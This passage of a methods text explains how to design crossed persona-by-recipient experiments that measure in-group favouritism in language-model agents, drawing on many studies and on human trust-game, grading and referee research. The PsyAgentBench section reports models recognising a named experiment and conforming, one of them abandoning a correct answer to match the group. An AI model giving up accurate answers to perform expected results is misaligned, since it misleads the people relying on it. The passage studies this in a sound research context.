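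Using one label per group also has a drawback, however. Every matched prompt in those grids repeats the same words on both sides, as in "You are a Hindu" followed by "a Hindu describes a situation", so the model may be reacting to the repetition. In the race grid, only 18 of the 86 matched pairs repeat the exact name, and the 8B model also gave high ratings to pairs such as a Latino and a Hispanic person, so repetition is an unlikely explanation for that model's race score. The best design is therefore to use several names per group, with the same number for each group, and average within groups.

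Li and colleagues also fully crossed five genders and, separately, four races, with one label per group. Besides the science questions, they had one agent try to change another's mind about a contested claim, after removing claims that mentioned race or gender. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In 11 of 12 comparisons, agents with the same persona adopted each other's views more often than the average pair did. The largest difference was in Gemini's persuasion results for race, with rates of 46.0% for same-persona pairs and 33.7% for the average pair.

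Those figures understate the match effect because the average over all pairs includes the matched ones. With four races, a quarter of the pairs match, so the match effect is 4/3 of the difference, or 16.4 points instead of 12.3. With five genders, the multiplier is 5/4. The twelve corrected match effects range from −3.3 to 16.4 points, and all six in the persuasion task are above 4.

### Crossing several attributes at once

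A researcher may want to know which of several resemblances between persona and recipient matters. Crossing two attributes with two values each, say race and religion, takes four personas and four recipients, or 16 cells. Three such attributes take eight of each, or 64 cells. Each added two-valued attribute multiplies the number of cells by four. Wegner and Crano's experiment with the dropped computer cards had 16 such cells, since it crossed the race and sex of the experimenter with those of the student.

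In the 16-cell grid, persona and recipient share both race and religion in four cells, only race in four, only religion in four, and neither in four. Suppose the averages are as follows.

| What persona and recipient share | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
| Race only | 54 |
| Religion only | 58 |
| Both | 62 |

Cells where the persona and recipient share a religion average 60 and the others 52, so the match effect of religion is 8 points. Cells where they share a race average 58 and the others 54, so the match effect of race is 4 points. Both estimates use the answers from all 16 cells.

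The crossing also tests whether the effects of sharing a race and sharing a religion add up. Here, sharing both adds 12 points, the sum of 4 for race and 8 for religion. If the bottom row were 70 instead of 62, sharing both would add 8 points more than that sum. The match effects would rise to 12 for religion and 8 for race, and reporting only those effects would hide how much of each comes from pairs who share both.

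To save money, a researcher can run only some of the cells (a fractional design). The standard half of a 16-cell design keeps the cells in which the four codes of +1 and −1 multiply to +1, which here are the cells where persona and recipient share both attributes or neither. Race and religion then always match or differ together, so the researcher cannot separate the effect of matching on race from the effect of matching on religion. Another half keeps all four recipients but only two personas, a white Christian and a Black Muslim. This separates the recipient's race from the recipient's religion, but if the white Christian persona favours white recipients, the researcher cannot tell whether the persona's race or its religion is responsible. No half chosen by such a rule isolates both match effects.

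With three attributes, a researcher can drop half of the 64 cells and keep only those in which persona and recipient share all three attributes or exactly one. This separates the three match effects as long as they simply add up. If sharing both race and religion brings a bonus beyond their separate effects, the researcher will mistake that bonus for the effect of matching on the third attribute. Since calls to a language model are cheap compared with human participants, running fewer scenarios usually makes more sense than dropping cells.

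### Degrees of similarity

A grid with three attributes also lets researchers score similarity by counting how many attributes the persona and recipient share, from zero to three. This count assumes that each attribute matters equally, which researchers can check by comparing the separate match effects.

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, measured degrees of similarity in another way. They took personas from a large public collection and had a language model write six variations on each, from "completely unrelated" to "almost same". They scored these from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and treated the upper three as in-group peers and the lower three as out-group. The model under test first answered a multiple-choice question alone, then saw the answers of one in-group and one out-group peer, in random order, and answered again.

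In the main test, the two peers gave different wrong answers. Lei and colleagues looked only at cases in which the model had first answered correctly. They measured how often it switched to the in-group peer's answer, minus how often it switched to the out-group peer's. The results below are in percentage points and come from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions.

| Difference in similarity between the two peers | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
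|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3 | 5.1 | 12.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | −2.7 | 16.1 | 28.9 | 35.5 |

Lei and colleagues report figures for three models on six sets of questions. In all 18 combinations, the preference for the in-group peer was larger at the greatest difference than at the smallest, though it did not always rise steadily in between. The preference nearly vanished when they hid the peers' personas, so the descriptions must have caused it. It was also much smaller when the model saw only one peer. On MMLU-Pro, for example, GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer from an in-group peer 38.3% of the time and from an out-group peer 30.8% of the time.

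But the descriptions may matter for a reason other than similarity. In the sample prompt, the model plays a software engineer. Its in-group peer is a data scientist who values analytical thinking, and its out-group peer is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. Even another artist might trust the data scientist more on an exam question. Testing this would require giving an artist persona the same two peers, a step Lei and colleagues don't describe. They wrote a separate set of peers for each persona and drew its in-group and out-group peers from that set, so no peer had to be in-group for one persona and out-group for another.

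Some balancing may have happened by accident, because the starting personas were varied and an artist's unrelated peer could well be an engineer, but the procedure does not guarantee it. If the language model tended to make unrelated peers sound less competent, the results would show favouritism in every row. Lei and colleagues checked that the variations followed the intended order of similarity, but this does not test whether the variations were equally credible.

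Testing both personas with both peers separates the effect of similarity from one peer's general advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer persona adopts a data scientist's wrong answer 30% of the time and an artist's 15%, while an artist persona adopts the data scientist's 25% of the time and the artist's 20%. The similarity effect is the average of the matched pairs (30 and 20) minus the average of the mismatched pairs (15 and 25), or 5 points. Averaged over both personas, the data scientist's answer is adopted 10 points more often than the artist's. Testing only the engineer would have shown a 15-point preference for the similar peer, 10 points of which come from the data scientist's general advantage.

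### Swapping arbitrary labels

When the groups are arbitrary, a researcher can balance recipient effects without crossing every possible name. Suppose the groups are called Blue and Gold, and the model might favor the word "Gold" whatever its persona. Running each scenario once with a Blue persona and once with a Gold one makes each name the in-group once and the out-group once. For two names, this is the full 2 × 2 crossing. With twenty names, a full crossing would have 400 cells, but the researcher can draw two names at random for each run and let preferences for particular names average out. In a small experiment, this balance is only approximate, but running every pair again with the roles swapped makes it exact.

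In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) split eight agents into two groups with labels such as Circle and Square, and randomly reshuffled the labels for each experiment. An agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, once with the labels visible and once with them hidden. For GPT-4.1 mini, showing the labels increased the in-group's lead by 6.2 points when the agent could not keep any points for itself, but by only 1.8 when it could. The newest models Chen tested, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, showed almost no effect of the label in either version. Because the labels were reshuffled, a general liking for "Circle" is unlikely to explain the favouritism in the other models.

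Arbitrary labels also remove the influence of what a model has learned about real groups. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) compared groups named after the painters Klee and Kandinsky, as in a famous human experiment on favouritism, with nonsense groups assigned by coin flip. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B gave its own group an advantage of 22% to 25% of the available points in the painter version and 13% to 15% in the coin-flip version. The comparison is shaky because the model refused to answer at different rates in the two versions, but it suggests that some of the favouritism does not depend on recognising the original groups.

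Labels that are not arbitrary can also be misleading because they may coincide with real differences between the agents. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), agents built on several families of models, such as Gemma and Qwen, elected a leader or voted to exclude one another. Agents that shared a family label tended to form factions. The cause might have been the label, or it might have been that models from one family produce similar reasoning and writing. Del Giudice and colleagues therefore shuffled the labels, so that an agent built on Qwen might carry the label Gemma.

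The score measures how closely the factions followed the labels, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect fit. In elections with nine agents and families of equal size, it was 0.53 with true labels and 0.35 with shuffled ones. Without labels, the factions matched the agents' real families at only 0.08. In the exclusion game, the three scores were 0.76, 0.69 and 0.04. The label alone therefore produced most of the effect. The drop in the elections may partly reflect real similarity, or agents noticing that a label did not fit. Factions also formed when colours replaced the family names, so the reputation of particular companies' models cannot fully explain them.

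*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes the same kind of swap for models that grade text. Each judge rated its own selections and another model's, with each source labeled in some trials as "your own selection" and in others as "another language model". Crossing the true source with the label gives four cells, two of them falsely labeled, and separates the judge's preference for its own work from its reaction to being told that the work is its own.

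Averaging over swapped group names removes the model's preferences among the names without measuring them, whereas full crossing allows a researcher to measure them. This does no harm when the names are Circle and Square. But if the groups are Christians and Muslims, an audit also needs to find any general preference for one of them, so the researcher has to keep the cells separate and report the recipient's main effect alongside the match effect.

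## Giving the model a persona and choosing what to measure

In Hou and colleagues' grids of emotion ratings, Llama-3.1-70B gave nearly the same number in every cell. The model may treat all groups alike, but it may also have ignored its assigned persona, such as Hindu, missed the identity of the person describing the event, such as Jewish, or rated the story too mechanically for any preference to affect the number. Each of these would produce a match effect near zero, but only equal treatment of the groups would be evidence that the model is fair.

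A crossed grid can therefore measure favouritism only if the model adopts the persona, registers the recipient's identity, and gives an answer that can reflect a preference. Experimenters test such conditions with manipulation checks, which are extra measurements of whether a change in the materials had the intended effect.

A null result is more informative if a check shows that the model can perceive the trait being varied, because otherwise the model might simply have missed it. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), language-model agents played a game of hidden roles in which some speakers used a restricted range of language. Both the model listeners and the two researchers could tell the low-range speaker from the high-range one in every pair. The agents trusted the restricted speakers no less, and the estimates were precise to within 0.03 points on a 10-point scale.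 Since the agents could perceive the difference, this is good evidence that it did not affect their trust.

### Checking the persona

The easiest way to check a persona is to question the model in character. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) gave a standard personality questionnaire to a model prompted to be extroverted or introverted. On a 5-point scale of extroversion, the extroverted version averaged 5.00 and the introverted version 1.27. A separate model then classified each version's personality from its conversations with a simulated user.

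The second step matters because a model can describe a persona correctly without acting on it. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested this with the trust game. One player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. The researchers asked three models from 2024 how traits such as age or education would affect the amount people sent, and then had each model play the game as 50 personas. They ranked the groups by amount sent and compared the predicted order with the actual one, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. When the models predicted dollar amounts, the median correlation over nine traits was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.00 for Llama 3.1 8B. Asking a model its religion and getting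 the answer "I am a Hindu" is an even easier test to pass than predicting behavior, since the answer is in the system prompt.

A persona can also change more than the researcher intended. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a simulated user's appetite for risk and found that the model's choice of phone-case colour changed too. They then stated in the prompt that the user had no colour preference. Across five models and 477 test situations covering two such pairs of traits, changing the first trait still moved the unrelated choice by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of situations. In one investment experiment, adding colour labels to the funds shifted the estimated effect of risk appetite by 25.5 points, even though the models correctly reported having no colour preference.

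Crossing persona with recipient identity cancels out any side effect of the persona that makes the model more generous to everyone, but not one that depends on some other difference between the recipients. Suppose a Christian persona also makes the model more generous when a story mentions a small town, and only the Christian recipient's story mentions one. The extra generosity would then look like religious favouritism, which is another reason to keep the scenario the same for every recipient.

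A better way to check whether the model has adopted a persona is to observe its behaviour in a task without a recipient. *MatrAIx* (2026) tested traits such as writing extensive inline comments by running personas with the trait and matched personas with its opposite through a task. A judge model then decided from the record of their actions whether each persona had behaved as described. For religion, a researcher could ask the Christian and Muslim personas to plan a week of meals and days off. If the plans differ in the expected ways, the persona is affecting what the model does, and similar help ratings across all persona-recipient pairs become more informative.

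Human experiments suggest that how strongly a participant adopts an identity also matters. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises a study by Gagnon and Bourhis, who put 94 undergraduates into groups by coin toss and had them distribute resources. Students who identified strongly with their group favoured it significantly more than those who identified weakly. However, Gagnon and Bourhis measured identification after the allocation, so some students may have reported a strong attachment because they had just favoured their group. With a language model, researchers can avoid this problem by asking about identification in a separate copy of the conversation.

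### Checking the recipient

A researcher can check whether the model registered the recipient's identity by asking it, again in a separate copy, which group the recipient belongs to. Almost any current model will answer correctly when the prompt contains an explicit label such as "a Muslim man", but such labels may also reveal that the prompt is a test of fairness.

*Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) measured how much models' decisions change when they have to infer a person's identity. It gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas about a person whose race and gender the prompt either stated or encoded in a logic puzzle. With the hardest puzzles, the models turned against the person 4.4 percentage points more often than with stated labels, while the rate of decisions for them rose by only 0.9 points. Twelve of the 13 models in the main analysis worked out both race and gender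 in more than 93% of the hard puzzles, and the shift remained among correct solutions. The models therefore had the same information in both versions but used it differently. Solving a hard puzzle may also disturb the decision that follows, though that would probably push decisions in both directions.

Names, dialects and earlier conversations convey identity more naturally than explicit descriptions. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares all four kinds of cue and finds that they can lead to different conclusions. A grid that uses one kind of cue measures only the response to that cue. If a grid with explicit labels shows no favouritism, a second grid with a less direct cue would show whether that result depends on the label, as long as a check confirms that the model still identifies the group.

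### How much persona to give

The simplest persona is a single line, such as "You are a Hindu". Adding strict instructions to stay in character widened the nationality gap for the smaller Llama model in Hou and colleagues' study. A persona can also be a life story several pages long.

More detail does not always make a persona more useful. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compares four ways of building personas. Their average scores for matching human results were within a point of each other, but they differed widely on individual tests. One test checked whether the personas reproduced a published finding that people give less fake information to a website that links to a privacy policy. Personas primed with views on security and privacy gave fake information in at least 99 of 100 cases, with or without the link. Personas primed for the scenario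 did so in 100 cases without the link and 21 with it, close to the published effect. On questions about attitudes, however, the security-primed personas scored best of the four and the scenario-primed ones scored worst.

A persona can also determine the result. Bose's benchmark, PsyAgentBench, includes an experiment on returning favours, in which another agent does or does not do the model a favour, then makes a burdensome request. The model always complied when its persona was described as warm and cooperative, and almost never did when the persona was sceptical and independent-minded. The favour made no difference with either persona, so the experiment measured only the persona's effect.

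*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit whose September 2026 version covers 576 simulations of social behaviour, found that 50.6% of prompts imposed constraints that determined the outcome in advance. The audit's rule is that a persona may include a trait if the research question is about people with that trait. Selfish personas are acceptable in a study of how selfish people play a game, but not in a study of how people in general play it. By the same rule, a researcher testing for religious favouritism can tell the model that it is a Hindu, but not that it is loyal to other Hindus, because that would test whether the model follows instructions.

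### Simulated Democrats and Republicans

Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, tried to reproduce the favouritism that American partisans show in experiments with money. They used base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. They argue that assistant training weakens unpleasant human traits and so makes a model worse at imitating people.

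The researchers generated each persona by asking a base model questions from a life-history interview, starting with a request for its life story. They then chose the personas whose demographics best matched the participants in four human studies. Stating the year of the human study strengthened the persona, as did consistency filtering, which restated the persona's identity and party during the simulation and removed implausible responses.

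In the dictator game, a player divides $10 with another person, knowing only that person's party. Moon and colleagues fully crossed Democratic and Republican personas with Democratic and Republican recipients. In their simulation of a 2014 study with Mistral-Small, a base model with 24 billion parameters, Democrats gave $4.56 to Democrats and $3.70 to Republicans, while Republicans gave $3.95 to Republicans and $3.38 to Democrats. The match effect, which is the average increase in giving when the parties match, was 72 cents, compared with 67 cents among the human participants. The main effect of the recipient's party was only 15 cents, so nearly all the partisanship is in the interaction. On average, the simulated players gave about 70 cents more than the human participants, but this difference cancels out of the match effect.

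The researchers compared the backstories with three shorter personas built from the same demographic facts, and applied the date and the filtering to all of them. The table gives the match effects for Mistral-Small, in dollars for three of the games and in raffle tickets for the 2015 trust game.

| Form of the persona | Dictator, 2014 | Dictator, 2019 | Trust, 2015 | Trust, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
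| Questions and answers | 0.47 | 1.96 | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| Short biography, "I am" | 0.58 | 1.73 | 0.75 | 1.74 |
| Short biography, "You are" | 0.40 | 1.83 | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| Long backstory | 0.72 | 2.38 | 0.94 or 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 2.40 | 0.93 | 1.94 |

The backstories came closest to the human result in both dictator games. Their advantage is less clear in the trust games, since the "I am" biography did about as well in 2019. Moon and colleagues report two different figures for the backstories in the 2015 trust game.

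The date and the filtering mattered at least as much as the length of the persona. In the 2015 trust game, adding both to the backstories raised the match effect from 0.04 to 0.94. A researcher who had used the backstories alone would have concluded that party did not affect the simulated partisans' choices. In the 2014 dictator game, the two steps together raised the match effect from 0.33 to 0.72, although adding the date alone lowered it to 0.14.

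The close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because the human results were already public. The models' training data may have described those results, and the researchers could see which settings came closest to matching them. The fit is also on American party politics, on which the training data are unusually rich.

Moon and colleagues then recombined the features of the two dictator studies, swapping the year, the participants and the wording of the instructions. The wording had the largest effect, with the match effect averaging 0.88 under the 2014 instructions and 2.06 under the 2019 ones. Changing the year from 2014 to 2019 added only 0.40, and changing the participants made almost no difference. The 2019 instructions repeated the recipient's party in capital letters in the final question, which may have made it harder to overlook. The 2014 instructions told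 players that the more money they obtained, the more successful they would be. Either difference could be responsible, and both are easy to introduce by accident when writing a scenario.

### An outcome that can reveal a preference

The outcome measure needs to be sensitive enough to detect small differences. One way to check is to change something that ought to affect the score. If a model gives the same score to a tenant who lost his job and to one who spent the rent on a holiday, the score is unlikely to reveal a weaker preference between a Christian and a Muslim. Scores that are all near the top of the scale are also unlikely to reveal such a preference.

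The form of the question also affects the model's answers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. Asking the model to rank applicants rather than rate them changed its answers about as much as the names did.

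Outcomes can also differ in whether the model gives anything up when it makes a choice. Chen studied this most thoroughly, running the experiment with reshuffled group names on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, in some 4,400 small societies of agents and about 3.3 million model calls. In one version, the prompt stated that the agent dividing the ten points would receive nothing either way. In the other, the agent could also keep points for itself. Favouritism is how many more points the in-group member receives than the out-group member, and the label effect is how much showing the group names increases that difference.

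In all twelve OpenAI models with a costless label effect above 3 points, the effect fell when the decision became costly, as already described for GPT-4.1 mini. Their median fell from about 6 points to about 2. Chen's explanation is that a costless division between two people prompts the model to act out its group membership, and that it mostly stops doing so when the decision is costly.

Part of the fall in favouritism is arithmetic, because an agent that keeps four of its ten points has only six to give, so its favouritism cannot exceed six. When agents had no history together, they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average, depending on the model. Reporting the in-group's share of the points given away, alongside the difference in points, would help distinguish a weaker preference for the in-group from giving less overall.

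It is also unclear what value keeping points has for a language model, which cannot spend them. When Chen changed the costless prompt one phrase at a time, deleting the sentence about receiving nothing cut the share of all-or-nothing divisions from more than half to 25%. The agent still had no way to keep points, so wording alone accounts for some of the costless effect. Adding the option to keep points reduced that share to zero. Researchers who want to know how a model will treat real recipients should therefore measure a decision close to the real one, including what the model would have to give up or withhold from someone else.

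### When a label effect of zero is informative

The label effects for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 were at or near zero, which on its own would be as ambiguous as the flat grid from Llama-3.1-70B. Chen resolved much of this ambiguity by giving the agents something else to react to.

Before the allocation, the agents normally played ten rounds together and saw how everyone had divided their points. Chen replaced this record with scripted ones in which each group favoured its own members, everyone split their points evenly, or the agent's own group favoured the other group. The next table compares the label effects in the two versions of the task with the favouritism that followed two of the scripts, all on a scale from −10 to 10.

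| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | After each group favoured itself | After own group favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 5.97 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 8.23 | −8.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 8.96 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 5.61 | −6.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 7.21 | −5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 5.74 | −5.91 |
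| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.83 | −3.23 |

After the script of even splits, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points for every model. When agents played live, Astra had split its points five and five in 590 of 592 replies. But it strongly favoured its own group after seeing groups favour themselves, and strongly favoured the other group after seeing its own group do that. An inability to use group information therefore does not explain its even splits, and neither does an outcome measure that could not change. Chen's explanation is that Astra agents start with an even split, see that everyone else has done the same, and continue. Astra also showed signs of taking on its group membership. After a member of its group won a tournament, the share of Astra agents that gave up a point to display the group's badge rose from 0% to 79%.

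Opus 5.5 is a partial exception. It copied its group's generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied the group's favouritism towards its own members. It also gave outsiders 4.02 points more when the in-group candidate had been stingy to it and the outsider generous. Its giving could clearly change, so the weak copying of favouritism suggests some resistance to favouring its own side. There is less evidence for the Claude models than for the others because Chen ran only some of the tests on them, with eight societies per condition.

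These scripted results come from decisions made with group names hidden, but the agents could still recognise candidates by their handles. When Chen gave the candidates new handles in the live societies, favouritism with group names hidden fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. The agents had been reacting to individuals they remembered, and they needed the group names to apply what they had seen to strangers.

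### Preference or performance

A model that is told it is a Hindu and then favours Hindus may be acting out its idea of how a Hindu would behave. It may also recognise the experiment and give the textbook result. The PIMMUR audit showed six frontier models the instructions from its 576 simulations and asked what each study was about. The models answered correctly 65.2% of the time overall, and about 95% for bargaining games such as the dictator game.

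PsyAgentBench tests how much it matters whether a model recognizes a classic experiment. Bose either named each experiment in the prompt or disguised it as a routine task, and used either the textbook material or invented material with the same structure. Bose crossed these versions with an agreeable persona, a disagreeable persona and no persona.

The clearest result comes from versions of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. Without a persona, gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the task was disguised. When the prompt named the experiment, it conformed 83.3% of the time with lines and 39.2% with invented strings of symbols. In some of these replies, it gave the right answer and then changed it to match the group. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either version.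 But with an agreeable persona and the experiment named, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46.2% of the time with lines and only 3.8% with symbols, as one would expect if it was recalling the famous version with lines.

In the experiment on arbitrary groups, the persona affected both the model's favouritism and its willingness to answer. When the prompt named the experiment, the disagreeable persona reduced the in-group's advantage from between 13% and 25% of the points to about 8%. When the groups were named after painters, gpt-oss-120B refused 23.8% of the time without a persona, but only 2.5% with the agreeable persona and 1.9% with the disagreeable one. Dropping refusals would therefore mean comparing differently filtered sets of answers. Bose's personas were single sentences that mentioned group harmony or disagreeing with others, so the model may have just followed them as instructions. Except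 on conformity, the completed experiments used only gpt-oss-120B.

A researcher can use this method by running the crossed design twice, once with a recognisable game and once with an ordinary task such as ranking requests for help. If the match effect also appears in the ordinary task, recall of a famous experiment is a less likely explanation. Role-play could still explain the effect, but the model may not be acting out the beliefs it states about the people it plays. Mannekote and colleagues found that such beliefs often predicted poorly how the same model behaved in the role.

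A tenant who gets less help from a chatbot with a Christian persona loses the same amount whether the chatbot prefers Christians or is portraying a person who does. The harm can extend to factual questions. When Lei and colleagues had one peer give the right answer and the other a wrong one, persona agents improved more if the right answer came from the peer who resembled them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored correct answers from dissimilar peers. A company that deploys such agents is responsible for the combination of model, persona and instructions, and an audit of that combination can treat the match effect as real behaviour and test remedies for it. In the same study, telling GPT-4o agents to judge arguments only on their logic reduced the bias more than either of two more elaborate prompts.

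It is much harder to infer a disposition of the underlying model. In Moon and colleagues' simulations, the same model favoured Democrats as a Democrat and Republicans as a Republican, so neither preference can belong to the model in general. It is also hard to credit the model with a general tendency to favour its assigned group, because the size of that tendency changed with the date in the prompt and the wording of the instructions, and Chen could reverse it with a script. Chen also found that rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of shared history on GPT-4.1 mini, reducing it from 3.77 points to −0.10.

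Models also differ in ways that a persona does not override. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) built small social networks of agents and rotated the personas among the models that ran them. In networks with four models, the choice of model explained 31.7% of the variation in how many comments an agent's posts received, while the persona explained 5.6%. They measured the attention an agent attracts, not how it treats others, but the same rotation would work in a design that crosses personas with recipients. A researcher needs to test several models before claiming that Hindu personas favour Hindus, and several kinds of persona before claiming that one model favours its own group.

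## Adding neutral personas and unlabelled recipients

A match effect of 10 points can arise because the model gives its persona's own group 10 points more than it would give anyone else, or because it gives the other group 10 points less. A two-by-two grid cannot separate these explanations because every recipient in it belongs to one group or the other.

Researchers can separate them by running the same scenario with the group detail removed. They then compare both labelled recipients with the unlabelled one, under the same persona:

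in-group gain = score for the in-group − score for the unlabelled recipient

out-group loss = score for the unlabelled recipient − score for the out-group

Adding the in-group gain and the out-group loss cancels the unlabelled score and leaves the in-group's score minus the out-group's. The average of this difference over the personas is the match effect. Suppose two models both give 60 to recipients in the persona's own group and 50 to out-group recipients. If the first gives the unlabelled recipient 50 and the second gives 60, the first has an in-group gain of 10 and no out-group loss, while the second has no gain and a loss of 10.

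The difference matters to a company that wants to remove the bias by deleting every mention of religion from the requests. With the first model, everyone would get 50, so one group would lose 10 points and nobody would gain. With the second, everyone would get 60.

The unlabelled recipient's prompt also differs from the others in that it mentions no group. A model might be more generous to anyone who mentions a church or a mosque, whatever the model's persona. Researchers can measure this effect with a neutral persona, which has no group identity. In the following invented grid, the neutral persona gives labelled recipients 4 points more than it gives the unlabelled one.

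| | Recipient A | Recipient B | Unlabelled recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 60 | 54 | 50 |
| Persona B | 54 | 60 | 50 |
| Neutral persona | 54 | 54 | 50 |

Personas A and B appear to have an in-group gain of 10 and an out-group loss of −4, which means they treat even the out-group better than the unlabelled recipient. Subtracting the 4 points that any label adds leaves a gain of 6 and a loss of zero, while the match effect is 6 both before and after the subtraction.

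The neutral persona also measures general preferences directly. If the model gave recipient A 58 and recipient B 54 under this persona, it would be favouring group A without having a group of its own. The recipient's main effect in the two-by-two grid is a less direct measure because one-sided favouritism can also produce it. Hou and colleagues' grids include an unspecified "person" and so contain the cells needed for these comparisons, but their gap score leaves those cells out.

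### Anonymous players and nameless exams

In 1957, the economist Gary Becker distinguished discrimination against a group from discrimination in favour of one, which he called nepotism. He thought researchers could not use data to distinguish the two. In *Discrimination and Nepotism* (2002; journal version 2005), Fershtman, Gneezy and Verboven separated them by adding anonymous players to the trust game, in which one player sends money to another and may get some back.

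In Belgium, 302 students from Flemish and Walloon universities played in pairs. The sender in each pair had 2,000 francs and learned that the other player was from a Flemish university, a Walloon one, or another Belgian university. In Israel, each sender was a student at an ultra-orthodox college and had 200 shekels. The other player was from another ultra-orthodox college, a secular college, or an unnamed one. The table shows the average amounts sent.

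| Sender | To own group | To anonymous player | To other group | In-group gain | Out-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flemish (francs) | 1,009 | 1,050 | 536 | −41 | 514 |
| Walloon (francs) | 1,200 | 1,120 | 745 | 80 | 375 |
| Ultra-orthodox (shekels) | 133.2 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 38.2 | 0.9 |

Both Belgian groups treated anonymous players much like their own members and sent far less to the other group, so nearly all of the match effect comes from sending less to the out-group. The ultra-orthodox students treated anonymous players like secular ones and sent more only to their own group, which is nepotism in Becker's sense. The money returned did not justify the Belgian senders' distrust. Flemish students who sent at least 1,500 francs earned an average return of 54% from Walloons but 19% from other Flemish students.

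The Belgian result is stronger than the Israeli one because both groups were senders. Flemish recipients averaged 877 francs across the two kinds of sender and Walloon recipients 868, so there was almost no general preference for either group. The Israeli experiment had no secular senders, who might also have sent more to ultra-orthodox players, perhaps because they thought them more honest. The 38 shekels would then reflect a general preference for ultra-orthodox players rather than favouritism towards one's own group. Each cell in both countries had only 22 to 29 pairs, so the in-group gain of zero in Belgium is a rough estimate.

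In *Endophilia or Exophobia* (2012; final version 2016), Feld, Salamanca and Hamermesh applied the method to real exams at Maastricht University in the Netherlands. Students in the first three rows of each block had yellow sheets on their desks with instructions to write only their ID number. Everyone else wrote their name as usual, which let graders guess whether a student was German or Dutch. The experiment covered 1,495 exams in 25 courses, marked by 42 graders.

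The table gives the average scores in standard deviations.

| | Name visible | Name hidden | Effect of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader and student share a nationality | 0.289 | 0.124 | +0.165 |
| They do not | 0.183 | 0.155 | +0.028 |

Students who shared the grader's nationality received grades 0.165 standard deviations higher when their names were visible, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 57th percentile. Other students did not receive lower grades, and their small gain could easily be chance. For gender, the in-group gain was 0.076 standard deviations and not quite significant, and again there was no out-group loss.

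Feld and his co-authors needed a separate nameless baseline for each row because German and Dutch students write different exams. A researcher testing a language model can give every recipient the same story, so one unlabelled version serves as the baseline for all of them.

The names also signalled nationality less clearly than the labels used in most language-model experiments. Nine staff members who guessed nationalities from a list of names recognised about 65% of the German and Dutch ones. Graders could not favour someone for a nationality they did not recognise, so the true gain from a recognised nationality may be larger than 0.165.

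### Referees with no neutral colleague

Some settings have no neutral cell, so even unlimited data can't reveal the split. *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees* (Price and Wolfers, 2010) found that basketball players received more personal fouls from officials of the other race than from officials of their own. The bias was large enough to affect the outcome of an appreciable number of games, but Price and Wolfers say their results do not show whether it came from white or Black referees.

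Suppose, for example, that Black crews call 4.4 fouls a game on Black players and 5.2 on white players, while white crews call 4.4 and 5.0. Relative to Black players, white players do better with white crews by 0.2 fouls a game. This could be because Black crews are too hard on white players or because white crews are too easy on them. To tell which, we would need to know how many fouls a referee without a race would call, and no such referee exists.

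An outside standard of correctness can partly replace that referee. The league reviews decisions from the last two minutes of close games and publishes which were wrong. Mocan and Osborne-Christenson (2022), in *In-Group Favoritism and Peer Effects in Wrongful Acquittals*, used these reviews to look for bias in each kind of error. They found no racial favouritism in wrongly called fouls, but Black referees missed more fouls by Black players. White referees showed no such bias overall, but those working with two Black colleagues did.

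These referees were therefore too lenient with players of their own race, but they did not call undeserved fouls on players of the other race. This does not settle the earlier result, since Mocan and Osborne-Christenson studied later seasons, and other research had found that the original bias was gone by 2007 to 2010. The method also works for language models when the task has a right answer. If a model marks essays that experts have already marked, a researcher can see whether it overrates its persona's group or underrates the other. Requests for help with the rent have no correct score, so the researcher has to use the neutral cell as the baseline.

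### When people guess the missing label

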